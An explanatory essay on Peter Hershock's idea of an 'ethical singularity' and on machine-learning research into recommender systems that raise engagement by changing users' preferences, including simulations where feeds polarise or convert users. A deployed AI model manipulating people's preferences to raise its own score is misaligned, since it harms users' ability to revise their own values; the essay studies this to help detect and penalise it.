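# The ethical singularity: whether commercial AI could reshape the values it is meant to serve

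## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The ethical singularity is a hypothetical point at which automated systems satisfy and shape what people want so well that people can no longer evaluate and correct their own values. Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu who writes mainly on Buddhist thought, gave the phrase this meaning. He has in mind ordinary commercial systems, such as search engines, recommendation feeds and voice assistants. His worry applies even if these systems work properly and their makers mean no harm.

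A small, invented example illustrates the idea. Owen, who has always mended his own things, opens a video app to learn how to straighten a bicycle wheel. After he watches a few tutorials, the app offers more, then reviews of better tools and better wheels, and he watches the reviews for longer. He also asks the shopping assistant on his phone about spokes, and it saves a note that he likes cycling. A year later he owns two bicycles, follows half a dozen reviewers, and wants a set of carbon wheels that he would have found ridiculous the previous spring. He chose to watch every one of those videos. It is hard to tell from this alone whether anything went wrong. The app may have uncovered an enthusiasm he already had, he may have picked it up from a cycling club, or a year of videos may have changed what he wants.

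Hershock used the phrase "ethical singularity" in February 2020 in a talk at Harvard, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, and explained it that October in a working paper, *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology* (2020). It plays on "technological singularity", the imagined arrival of an artificial superintelligence that people cannot control. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function becomes infinite, and at the ethical one, Hershock writes, "the evaluation of value systems assumes infinite value". This is a metaphor, since he names no function and the paper gives no way to calculate how near the point is. His comparison with a black hole explains the idea better. Past the singularity, people would have no more chance of escaping their conflicting values than light has of escaping a black hole. Near the end of the paper, he describes it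 more plainly as the collapse of people's capacity and commitment to evaluate their aims together, once the means of satisfying desires become "perfectly automated".

The East-West Center's 2021 press report, *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"*, gives a somewhat different version, in which Hershock described the point at which AI shapes people's values instead of the other way round. Either can happen without the other. An app might shape Owen's values and leave him able to rethink them, and a person might be stuck with values that no app ever influenced. Hershock worries about both. In the Harvard talk he says that at 65 he would not want the values he had at sixteen still coming back to him. He raised the general concern again in April 2026 in *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, which describes AI systems that "map and reconfigure attentional patterns".

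Other writers use the term differently. In *The Ethical Singularity*, a consultant's blog post, Kaweske (2025) uses it for the moment when an AI reasons about ethics in ways that people can neither follow nor control. Bostrom (2003) had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, and *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) discusses the moral divergence that might follow. Hershock worries about what happens to people rather than what machines might become, and this worry applies even if AI gets no smarter than today's recommendation systems.

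### Desire, preference and value

Owen's wheels show the difference between a desire, a preference and a value, words that are often used interchangeably. A desire is a felt pull toward something one lacks. Owen feels one for the wheels when he finishes a review at eleven at night, and it has usually faded by breakfast. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whether stated or shown by choosing. Owen would rather spend the money on visiting his sister than on the wheels, however strongly he wanted them the night before. A value is a lasting standard for judging options and preferences across many situations. Owen thinks people should mend what they have before they buy something new. He applies this to coats and toasters as well as bicycles, he taught it to his children, and he feels slightly ashamed when he doesn't follow it.

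Now suppose he buys the wheels. His behaviour has changed, and so has a preference, at least as shown by what he buys. His value may not have changed at all. Perhaps the price halved, or he came into some money. Perhaps a reviewer pointed out, correctly, that his old rims had worn thin enough to fail, so he applied the same standard and reached a different decision because he knew more. Or perhaps he gave in to temptation and regretted it. To find out whether he had abandoned the standard, someone would have to look well beyond the purchase, for example at whether he still patches his coat, and whether he defends the purchase to his children or apologises for it.

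The opposite mistake is also possible. Owen might keep mending everything and buying nothing new, but now do it because his repair videos draw an audience. A record of his purchases would show no change.

Hershock sometimes fails to separate values from desires. In the Harvard talk, he describes machines feeding people's "values, aims, and interests" back to them, along with "our cravings". But a click records something closest to a desire, or at most a preference among the things on the screen. His own account of ethics needs the distinction, since the working paper treats ethics as judging among aims rather than getting better at reaching the aims one already has. Evidence that a feed changed clicks or sales therefore leaves open whether it changed people's values, which he cares about most.

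### How a commercial system learns from behaviour

These systems are optimisers, which means they choose actions to raise a measured score. The score might be minutes watched for a video app, sales for a shop, or how often people approve of the answers for a chatbot. Clicks, time spent and return visits are together called engagement. The company picks the score, and the software then predicts which actions will raise it and corrects its predictions based on the results.

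Here is a toy version with made-up numbers. The app holds an estimate of how many minutes Owen will watch each kind of video: 4 for a repair tutorial and 3 for a wheel review, where the 3 is mostly a guess based on people whose viewing resembles his. It mainly shows him tutorials, with the odd review thrown in to test the guess. He watches one review for 9 minutes. The software then moves its estimate a fifth of the way toward what happened:

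$$3 + 0.2 \times (9 - 3) = 4.2$$

Because 4.2 is higher than 4, a review comes first tomorrow. The correction is the feedback. The list is personalised because the numbers are Owen's own, so his neighbour, who watches cookery, gets a different list. Real systems predict many signals at once with far larger models, but they follow the same general loop. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, cites Aaron Schultz's argument that AI-driven technology captures attention so effectively because its contents change in real time to satisfy people's preferences.

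If Owen watches reviews for ten minutes at a time in March and fourteen in June, the app's estimate rises in the same way whether the app is detecting a taste he already had or giving him a new one. An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences caused by a system's choices about what to show or say. In the app's data, it can look exactly like successful learning. Telling the two apart would require knowing what Owen would have come to want with a different feed, or with none.

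Chat assistants usually work a little differently. Developers train the underlying model partly on ratings pooled from many people, so that it produces answers people tend to rate highly. The assistant adapts to an individual user mostly afterwards, using the conversation and any notes the service keeps. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a paper on generative AI and personal identity, observes that such systems can now reflect a particular user's preferences based on that user's prompts. Owen's assistant can steer every answer toward cycling without anyone retraining a model on Owen.

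How a company makes money influences which score it chooses to maximise. A video app that sells advertising can show more ads during a longer visit, so it has reason to maximise minutes watched. A chat service earns money from subscriptions and, in ChatGPT's case, from advertising too. Hershock places all this within the attention economy, in which companies capture people's attention, and the data it yields, and turn both into revenue. He describes users as both the customers and the producers of the data on which the algorithms train.

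In the working paper, Hershock goes further and writes that revenue growth depends ever more closely on how well machines discern what people value and predict "what we can be induced to want". His support for this strong claim is thin. He notes that the seven largest companies in the world by market value in 2019 all dealt in AI, e-commerce or connectivity. But Apple made most of its money that year from devices, and Microsoft made most of its money from software and computing services. The ranking shows where investors put their money, but it doesn't show that the companies earned theirs by predicting what people could be induced to want. The link between score and revenue also depends on how a company charges. Chatbot users on a flat subscription pay the same however often they use it, and heavier users cost the company more to serve.

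### Five claims in one

Hershock's worry contains at least five claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

1. Optimisers can gain by changing what people want, as well as by finding out what they want already.
2. The change reaches people's values and does not stop at tastes and purchases.
3. The change harms people, which means leaving them worse off, or wrongs them, which means violating what they are owed and can happen without any harm.
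4. The commercial aim makes matters worse than they would be if the same technology served some other purpose.
5. Past some point nobody can undo the change.

Different kinds of evidence bear on them. Mathematics and experiments can do much to show whether an optimiser gains by shifting someone's tastes, but no experiment alone will settle whether Owen was owed something he didn't get.

Suppose the app does gain by changing what Owen wants. After a year of watching reviews, he wants to watch more of them, and his viewing time doubles. He still believes in mending and still patches the coat, and he grumbles at himself for watching so much. The app's score has gone up without any change in his values.

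Or his values do move, and he is none the worse for it. Say the reviews led on to films about the factories that make the wheels, because he lingered on those too, and he now judges what he buys by how the maker treats its workers. He checked what the films claimed, argued it over with his sister, and would not go back. Novels and friends change people's values in much this way, and hardly anyone calls it an injury. (It is fair to object that the Owen who approves of the change is the Owen whom the change produced, so that his approval may not prove much. Philosophers disagree about how far that objection reaches.)

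Suppose instead that the year did hurt him. He borrowed money, dropped old friends, and came to look down on people with cheap bicycles. The profit motive might still not be to blame. A public broadcaster with no advertising might have set its own software to maximise minutes watched and changed him in the same way. The fault would then lie in the score, and changing the owner would not fix it. To blame commerce, we would need to show that companies under pressure to make money choose worse scores than other organisations do, or keep bad ones for longer after they see the damage.

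Even if commerce did make things worse, Owen may recover. He deletes the app in January, is bored for a fortnight, and by spring is back at his workbench. For the change to be permanent, he would have to lose the standard by which he could judge it bad, or the attention needed to apply that standard, not just form a strong habit. Hershock argues that satisfying desires can cause such a loss.

The later claims don't always depend on the earlier ones, either. Owen can run up debts over wheels while believing in mending as firmly as ever, so an app could do harm without altering anyone's values. And a system that kept serving a person the values he had at sixteen until he was sixty-five would leave him stuck without having changed what he wanted. A finding that feeds barely shift people's values would therefore count heavily against the idea that optimisers reshape them, but it wouldn't weaken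 the worry that people get stuck, and might even strengthen it.

One man's values could also change without his society losing the ability to question them. Owen's sister can still tell him that he has become a bore about wheels. Hershock defines the singularity as the loss of a capacity to evaluate aims *together*, so even if many people changed as Owen did, those who might have objected would also need to have changed or stopped paying attention. Personalised feeds don't obviously have that effect, since they send people in different directions and could leave a society with more disagreement to work with. Hershock argues instead that when every feed fits its user, people can avoid ever meeting someone who disagrees with them vehemently about how to live.

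## Hershock's argument that satisfying desires can end the power to revise them

People who avoid disagreement for an evening can still question their values. Hershock therefore needs a longer argument to show how feeds closely fitted to their users could lead to a society that can no longer correct itself. He develops it across the Harvard talk, the working paper and his later writing, and it runs roughly as follows.

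1. People can put down a tool, but they can't simply opt out of a technology, because a technology is a whole system of practices that changes how everyone lives.
2. In the attention economy, people take part in such a system twice over, as consumers of what it recommends and as producers of the data that trains it.
3. The data gives companies and states the power to predict people, and the power to predict them is also a power to shape them.
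4. This power works "through choice and craving" instead of coercion, so people see little reason to resist it.
5. People need control of their attention to form intentions of their own. Without it, they act from habit or impulse.
6. Ethics is "the art of human course correction": people judge their aims as well as their methods, and change direction. That takes free attention and free intention.
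7. Automated satisfaction of desires therefore erodes the capacity to correct course, and once the satisfaction is perfectly automated, the capacity collapses.

### From opting out to losing attention

Hershock uses guns to illustrate the difference between a tool and a technology. A lock that recognises the owner would fix a problem with the tool by keeping a child from firing the family pistol. It would not change the way weapons technology makes it seem worthwhile to hurt people from as far away as possible. Similarly, if Owen deleted his video app tonight, the bicycle shop would still stock what the reviewers recommend.

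But the distinction is hard to apply, because Hershock counts electricity grids among the tools that people can always opt out of. Few people would find it easier to give up electricity than a video app, so the difference can't be how hard it is to leave. A better claim is that one person's leaving doesn't undo what the system has done to everyone else. That is true, but Owen can still protect his own attention. Hershock told his Harvard audience that he had never owned a television and that this had helped his attention a lot.

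Hershock concedes in the working paper that participation in the system "is not total". He argues that this hardly matters in what the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt calls the expository society, where people willingly put their lives on display. That may explain why companies don't run short of data, but not how the people who stay out would lose the ability to question their values, or why everyone else would stop listening to them.

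The step from predicting people to shaping them also needs more support than Hershock gives it. In the talk, he describes a friend who left her wedding ring in a hotel bathroom, discussed it with her husband in their rental car, and later saw advertisements for wedding bands online. He thinks the car's navigation system passed on the conversation. An anecdote can't establish that, and something the couple looked up may have prompted the advertisements. Even if he is right, the advertisements responded to a want the couple already had, and predicting a want doesn't create it. Prediction becomes a power to shape when the same system also decides what people see next and learns from how they respond. Whether an optimiser gains by using that power is a question for formal models. Hershock (2025) does list the two powers separately in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, as a power to predict what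 people do and believe and a power to produce patterns of thought, emotion and action.

Hershock makes a stronger claim in *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, a feature he wrote for Buddhistdoor Global ahead of a conference in Taipei. Electrodes in the brain can produce movements that people claim as their own doing. Hershock calls the algorithms behind the attention economy "the computational equivalents of brain electrodes", since they cause behaviour that people will attribute to their own free will. If he is right, asking people whether a feed has changed them won't reveal much. But an electrode bypasses what the patient thinks, whereas Owen can judge a video, dislike it or switch it off. Hershock's comparison depends on the algorithm's control being just as direct, which is the point in dispute.

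Hershock's account of attention is more careful. He writes that attention gives people their sense of what could and should happen, and that intentions turn that sense into action. Desire begins as attention to something absent, and when it grows strong enough, the person stops weighing anything else. He allows that desire can also sharpen the mind when it comes with an intention to act. This account makes it plausible that Owen won't reconsider his life while he is watching a wheel review. But his capacity to reconsider it would collapse only if the reviews filled nearly all his waking hours or did damage that lasted after he stopped watching.

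Hershock's best argument for lasting damage is about skill. In the talk, he argues that people who hand remembering and research over to smart services let those abilities waste away like unused muscles, and he suggests that the abilities to parent and govern could weaken in the same way. Judging among values may well be an ability that people keep only by using it, but his examples don't show this. He says most people no longer know any phone numbers by heart, but someone who has stopped memorising numbers may have more attention for other things.

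In the working paper, Hershock admits that AI could instead make people feel the need to deliberate sooner, by bringing conflicts between values to a head faster, and that this could do a great deal of good. He doubts it will happen because the companies and governments that build these systems aren't acting purely out of altruism. That is a reason for suspicion, but it falls well short of showing that deliberation will fail.

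### Karma and craving

Hershock's Buddhism is part of the reason he expects satisfying desires to do damage. According to AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock*, he began practising in 1978 with a Korean Zen teacher, and he bases his view of technology on the Buddhist ideas of karma and interdependence.

Hershock (2025), in *AI, Consciousness, and the Evolutionary Frontier*, describes karma as a feedback loop in which people's lasting patterns of values, intentions and actions lead to matching patterns of outcomes and matching opportunities for what they do next. He rejects the everyday senses of karma as fate or cosmic justice. For example, a man who haggles over everything gets good prices, but his acquaintances deal with him warily, which gives him more occasions to haggle. Haggling politely won't free him from the loop unless he also stops wanting to come out ahead every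 time. Buddhists call the conflict, trouble and suffering that such loops can produce *duḥkha*.

Hershock connects karma to a much stronger doctrine, that relationships are more basic than the things they relate, so a separate self is only a useful abstraction. The feedback loop doesn't depend on that doctrine. Most of the seven steps require only that what people repeatedly do affects what they later want, which anyone who has watched a habit form can accept.

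Craving links karma to the attention economy. Buddhists distinguish *taṇhā*, a clinging desire that compels a person, from *chanda*, the desire to improve, which moves a person to practise. Hershock (2020) argues in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* that craving reinforces itself. To get better at getting what they want, people have to get better at wanting. Wanting means feeling that something is missing, so people who become expert at it can't stay satisfied with what they get. Suppose Owen buys the carbon wheels. Over the past year he has become very good at spotting what his bicycle lacks, so within a week he finds fault with the frame.

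The spiral is doubtful as a general law. A woman who moves next door to a good bakery gets better at getting bread, but she needn't want it more than before. The spiral is more convincing where somebody profits from the next desire. Hershock argues in the 2025 essay that digital platforms reward faster "desire turnover", and a shop does earn nothing from a customer who is content with his wheels.

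In the Harvard talk, Hershock's example of a good desire is a teacher's wish for her students to surpass her. To get what she wants, she has to become better at teaching more and more kinds of student. Presumably she too feels that something is missing, namely the skill she doesn't have yet, so a sense of lack can't be all that is wrong with craving. The important difference between her desire and craving is what the effort to satisfy each one builds. A single app can serve either kind of desire. Owen learned to straighten a wheel from the tutorials, while the reviews mainly taught him to want another one. If the app measures success in minutes watched, that measure doesn't distinguish between the two desires.

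### Three versions of the singularity

Hershock describes the singularity in three ways that aren't equivalent. In the first, evaluating values becomes infinitely important. In the second, the chance to correct course disappears. In the third, AI shapes people's values instead of reflecting them.

A question can be enormously important while people are still able to think about it. Kennedy and Khrushchev had every reason to examine their aims in October 1962, and they could still do so. Perhaps Hershock means that importance rises as the room for correction shrinks, much as a driver's decision matters more as the last exit approaches. Once the driver has passed it, deciding whether to take it has no practical value. On this reading, the "infinite importance" belongs to the period before the collapse. The reversal of influence between people and machines has no fixed place in this sequence,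 since it can happen without any collapse.

Even the idea of closing off room for correction is ambiguous. Hershock compares the coming trouble to climate change, where humanity has known the science for fifty years but failed to act because its environmental, economic, political and cultural values conflict. People constantly evaluate their aims in that case but can't agree. His account of craving suggests a different problem, in which people are so content that they stop questioning their aims. They would benefit from more disputes, rather than the better ways of settling them that a divided society needs.

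The idea of a point of no return also conflicts with Hershock's own account of karma. In that account, karmic patterns produce opportunities as well as outcomes, and in the 2025 article he writes that it is "always possible to change the way things are changing". Yet the AI & Faith interview reports his fear of a "karmic cul-de-sac" with perhaps no way out. It compares a future of engineered comfort to the realm of the gods in Buddhist cosmology, whose inhabitants live such long and pleasant lives that they lack the struggles through which people awaken. In traditional Buddhist teaching, even those lives end. His claim therefore fits his Buddhism best if it means that recovery becomes very difficult. Whether recovery could become impossible is partly a question for evidence.

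Hershock's estimates of the timing have been fairly steady, with overlapping ranges. In 2020 he thought the transformation would play out in perhaps ten or twenty years. In 2022 he put the singularity ten to twenty years away, and in 2025 he gave one or two decades for the risks of AI to become realities. These estimates are hard to check because there is no way to measure how near the singularity is.

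### Old desires returned or new ones made

Hershock's fear of still living at 65 with the values he had at sixteen is about systems that leave people's desires unchanged. He raises the same concern in the working paper, where he warns that algorithms could hold people hostage to their past likes and dislikes, and in his 2020 article, which ends with machines delivering to each person "exactly and only what we want". But the article also warns of the deliberate manufacture of individuals defined by their desires, and in the talk Hershock worries about children whose sense of their own interest forms from infancy through dealings with machines that work for companies and states. These are separate concerns, because a system can't both leave a teenager's desires unchanged and keep giving him new ones.

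The two fears can both be right if they apply at different ages. Machines might form a child's desires and then serve them back to the adult for the rest of her life. Or what people want might keep changing while their way of wanting stays the same. The second idea fits Hershock's writing better, since he describes the lives he fears as "lives of change without commitment". Owen might move on from wheels to frames to cameras, and still treat every dull evening as a reason to look for something to buy. If that is the worry, what matters is whether people still ask if a taste is worth having.

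Another difficulty with the example of the 65-year-old is that most people outgrow the values of their teens because of what happens to them, such as work, children, illness and the deaths of people they love. A feed that learns from behaviour would register these changes too, and would show the man what interests him at 65. To keep his values as they were at sixteen, the system would have to prevent these experiences or stop him from learning from them. Hershock thinks it might do this by removing friction. He imagines people who never have to wear clothes that don't fit or hear music they dislike, and children who never have a disappointing playtime. Removing these frustrations may deprive children of chances to learn how to cope with not getting their way, but it seems much less likely to shield a grown man from bereavement.

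### Why aligned AI worries him

AI developers often speak of alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users want, or act in line with human values. In the Harvard talk, Hershock calls alignment a good response to the wrong concern.

Hershock explains why by distinguishing problems from predicaments. People can solve a problem when they agree on what would count as a solution. In a predicament, they don't agree on this because their own values conflict, so they first have to work out which values to commit to. His 2025 essay therefore describes an "alignment predicament" alongside the technical alignment problem. People ask for both cheap flights and a stable climate, and for both privacy and closely personalized recommendations. If engineers built systems that delivered exactly what people asked for, serving all these wishes faster would intensify the conflicts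 between them, and the systems would also influence what people wished for next.

This is why Hershock calls AI that embodies human values "a profoundly frightening prospect" in *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), an interview about his 2021 book *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*. He has in mind genocides committed out of deeply held beliefs, arsenals of nuclear weapons, and half a century of burning fossil fuels after the danger was plain. He is also wary of the better values of any period. The AI & Faith interview gives Buddhism's own history of treating women as subordinate to men as an example of what could go wrong if people built one era's morals into the systems that shape everyone's lives.

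Hershock applies the same caution to himself. When the interviewer, Theodoor Richard, cited the economist E. F. Schumacher's view that education should teach the young what to do, Hershock called it presumptuous. He pointed out that earlier generations would have told their successors to press ahead with fossil fuels and to educate women for the home.

Hershock's objection is strong against systems that treat today's clicks as a record of what people value. It is weaker against alignment as such, because many people now value being able to change their minds. Owen might ask an assistant to help him stick to mending things, and to tell him when his spending no longer matches what he says he believes. An assistant that did this well would serve a value he already holds and leave him more room to revise the others. Hershock could fairly answer that few companies would build it unless it was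 profitable. But that is a problem with incentives, and it would not show that human values are too dangerous for machines to serve. He also does not suggest that a machine indifferent to human values would be safer, and he calls it prudent to prepare for a superintelligence with interests of its own.

In the working paper, Hershock makes a narrower criticism that is easier to accept. Many companies and governments have published principles that promise AI in line with human values, but he observes that the principles generally don't specify which values they mean or which should come first. They concentrate on faults that engineers can fix, such as biased training data, and don't address whether a system should exist at all.

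### Freedom of attention and an "ethical ecosystem"

Hershock's remedy starts with attention. Buddhists distinguish attention captured by the surface of things, often by provoking craving, from attention that a person directs deliberately and can sustain. In the 2020 article, Hershock proposes training the deliberate kind, through meditation among other practices, as a sort of vaccine against the attention economy. In his sense, people offered a thousand videos have freedom of attention only if they can ignore all of them as well as choose among them.

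Hershock doesn't think private discipline is enough. In the AI & Faith interview, he recommends "digital fasting" for individuals and "data strikes" for groups, arguing that AI systems can't improve without people's data. This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because a strike works only if people can withdraw. A strike might work if enough people withdrew together, but systems that companies have already trained would keep running.

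He also wants different designs. The four principles in his 2025 essay call for systems that

- support skilled human practices instead of replacing them,
- foster concentration over distraction,
- promote freedom of attention and of intention, and
- make room for the effort of becoming better at relating to others.

For Owen, this might mean an app that showed him how to straighten the wheel, asked him afterwards whether it ran true, and then stopped. A company could build that today, but the last principle is harder to turn into a design because someone would have to decide what counts as relating well.

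Richard questioned a central part of the remedy, objecting that Hershock blames much of the trouble on individualism while Buddhism seems to hold up individual awakening as an ideal. Hershock replied that people become distinctive individuals by improving the relationships they are part of, so awakening was never a private achievement. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes. But he also called the liberal idea of the individual a powerful fiction that should now be given up, because, he said, the evidence, even from subatomic physics, shows that only relations ultimately exist. Whatever physicists conclude about particles, it doesn't follow that Owen has no claims of his own against a company that manipulates him. Most people would also rely on the liberal idea of the individual to object to such a company. Hershock still says that having choices is better than having none, and he would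 presumably want to keep some protection for the person who makes them.

For society as a whole, Hershock proposes an "ethical ecosystem". He argues that every ethical system has blind spots, so no single one should govern AI everywhere. Confucians, liberals, Muslims, Buddhists, indigenous peoples and others should each contribute what the rest overlook. He wants ethical traditions to relate like species in an ecosystem, where their differences help sustain the whole, rather than like species in a zoo, which do nothing for one another.

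This would help a society that had stopped questioning itself, since people who live among working alternatives are more likely to notice their own assumptions. It is less clear what it would do for a deadlocked society. If one tradition wants to ban personalised feeds for children and another thinks parents should decide, somebody has to choose between them, and Hershock offers no procedure for doing so. He says people will have to improvise. He also asks everyone to resist making any single perspective universal. That is hard to accept for people who believe their own perspective is simply true, and the ecosystem would have to include them too.

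Hershock has since co-signed a manifesto that makes a collective version of the proposal, *Beyond the attention economy, towards an ecology of attending*. In it, Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2026) support policymakers' efforts to limit the harms of attention-seeking technology, but argue that these efforts often neglect the wider system in which people attend to things. They want people to design technology and use their attention with the aim of relieving suffering, and to treat attention as part of a web of bodily, technical and moral conditions. Soraj Hongladarom, who had earlier assessed Hershock's book in *A Review of Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2022), also signed the manifesto. A design that made its users more miserable would fail the manifesto's standard, but it is harder to judge a design that made them happy and incurious, which is the outcome Hershock fears most.

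## Why an optimiser can gain by changing what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more exact counterpart in machine learning to Hershock's step from predicting people to shaping them. A feed scored on clicks can raise its score by finding items its users already like, or by changing the users until they click more reliably on something it has to offer. Russell argued that software built to maximise clicks would therefore tend to make people more predictable. He thought this could push them toward extreme political views, because people with such views are easier to predict.

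A feed can get more clicks from a predictable reader, provided there is something she reliably clicks on. Suppose a reader clicks on half of all items at random. No feed can average more than one click from her for every two items it shows. If she came to click on every story about immigration and nothing else, a feed could get a click every time by showing her only those stories. A reader who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable, but a feed gets no clicks from her.

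Turning this into mathematics takes a user state that the system's actions alter and a score summed over time. Let $\theta_t$ stand for everything about the reader at step $t$ that affects how she responds, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood, and let $a_t$ be the item that the feed serves her. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim T(\theta_t, a_t), \qquad U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(\theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of her next state, $R$ is her chance of clicking, $U$ is the expected total, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps over which the system plans. Each item may earn a click now, and it also changes the reader who will see the later items. Software that searches for the sequence with the highest $U$ must account for both effects.

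### A feed with two kinds of item

Suppose the reader clicks on a news item with probability 0.5, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on an outrage item with probability 0.4, but each outrage item served raises that figure by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.9. The numbers are invented. The average number of clicks from each kind of feed would be:

| Items served | News only | Outrage only |
|---|---|---|
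| 3 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 15.25 |

In the last row, her chance of clicking rises from 0.4 to 0.9 over the first eleven outrage items, which bring in 7.15 clicks, and the remaining nine bring in 8.1. For up to eleven items, outrage leads news by $0.025\,n(n-5)$ clicks, which is negative below five items and positive above. Each news item brings in 0.5 clicks on average wherever it falls in the sequence, while each outrage item makes her more likely to click the next one or leaves her at the 0.9 limit. A mixture therefore never does better than the best pure feed.

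A system that plans over three items will therefore serve news, and one that plans over twenty will serve outrage, even though the reader and the score are the same. By lengthening the horizon, perhaps for a good reason, an engineer gave the system an incentive to make her angrier, though nobody told it to.

The result depends on the assumption that people like outrage more as they see more of it, and that news doesn't have this effect. If each outrage item made her more tired of outrage, planning further ahead would favour news more strongly. So planning further ahead creates an incentive to change people only where the optimiser can gain from changing them, and only experiments on people can show how often that is. The example also doesn't show that the change is bad. The same arithmetic would apply if the optimiser replaced outrage with lessons in mending wheels, which are dull at first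 and more absorbing with practice, and it would then be doing what a good teacher does.

### Simulated users

Research after Russell's book first asked when software would act on such an incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that an algorithm can change its own future data in two ways. A news feed can change its readers' interests, or it can drive away the readers it serves badly and keep those who are easy to serve. Driving readers away can make an audience look more extreme without changing anyone's mind, so a rise in angry clicks across a platform doesn't by itself show that anyone became angrier.

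Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the algorithm behaves as though it weren't there. The outrage feed's incentive is hidden if the software optimises only for the next click. They worried that engineers who didn't know about a hidden incentive could cause the algorithm to act on it by changing the training method, even without changing the score.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied feeds that plan ahead by design because they use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward over time. They say such a feed exploits "user tampering" if its training leads it to recommend something that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This is a precise version of the question of whether Owen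 would have come to want carbon wheels with a different feed. A programmer can answer it in a simulation by switching that effect off, which is impossible with a real person like Owen.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommended thirty items to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They represented a user by three numbers, her chances of clicking on items from each source. The "strong left" user, for instance, started at 0.4 for left-wing items and 0.1 for each of the others. They assumed that items from the opposing side made users more partisan, a rule based loosely on research into social media.

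For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained feed showed left-wing users mainly left-wing and centrist items, and their responses revealed which way they leaned. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing items, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half, it showed them left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right reversed. The centrist got what she already liked, since no recommendation in the simulation would have changed her preferences.

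Like the outrage feed, this strategy gives up some clicks early on to gain more later. It would also be hard to spot, because a run of right-wing items in a left-wing reader's feed looks like an attempt to show her a wider range of views.

The gain, however, was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained feed with a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. The crude rule got about as many clicks. They find this more worrying, because training kept producing the polarising strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. But it also means that a company in this position could have given up the polarising strategy and lost few clicks. Since the programmers wrote the polarising rule themselves, the simulation shows only that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, not that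 one exists among real readers.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, studied the related case of deliberate manipulation by giving simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage it. Russell's argument does not assume that anyone intends manipulation.

### Penalising a feed for the changes it causes

If a feed can change what people want as a side effect, its makers would do well to check for this before they launch it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do so. Engineers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer users' preferences and how these shift over time. They then run the new feed on the modelled users and see how their preferences change.

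Deciding whether a shift is bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues list "safe shifts", changes they are prepared to trust, and penalise a feed for straying from them, which avoids having to define a bad shift. They used two safe shifts: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would have happened under a feed that picked items at random, as a rough stand-in for natural change. For each, they took the items the user chose under the new feed and calculated how much she would have valued them with the safe preferences. A feed does badly on this test if users value its items only because it has changed their preferences.

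These are the results for simulated users, with higher numbers meaning more value:

| Feed | Judged by preferences at the time | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted feed best satisfied the preferences people had while using it, but what it gave them was slightly worse than nothing by the preferences they started with. With the penalty, the same kind of software stayed much closer to what people had originally wanted.

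Some of that success was guaranteed, because the penalised feed trained on the same measures that the table reports. Its users' engagement was also about 30 percent lower than with the unpenalised far-sighted feed. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would agree. When Carroll and colleagues replaced the users' true preferences with estimates from the trained model, as a real company would have to, the penalised feed still did better, although the estimates made the unpenalised feed look better than it was.

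Carroll and colleagues simulated all the users and deliberately chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. They made users with certain preferences choose less randomly than others, so that the feed could gain by shifting people towards those preferences. This built Russell's mechanism into the test, and they say that real settings may lack it. The random feed is also an odd model of how preferences change naturally. Without his app, Owen would go to the cycling club or talk to his sister rather than watch random videos.

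### Eight scores and their faults

A penalty restrains the incentive to change what people want but leaves it in place. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for a better score that might remove the incentive altogether.

One of their examples is a man called Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob would at first rate the exposure at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, the total falls to −100 after the first exposure, returns to zero after the second, and rises by 100 with each one after that. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

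They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states and can't return to the first once the system has moved him to the second. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, the system always does best by making the change, given a long enough horizon.

The sum has to use somebody's ratings, and Bob's differ before and after. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling this:

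| What the system tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | Converting Bob pays |
| Satisfaction with the whole period, by his final preferences | Converting him pays even sooner, because his early objections count for nothing |
| The same, by his initial preferences | The system can hold him to preferences he would have outgrown |
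| The same, by the preferences he would have had without the system | It can't help him improve on those, and may still push him away from them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, on condition that his preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | The system can still serve clickbait, and it becomes less useful |
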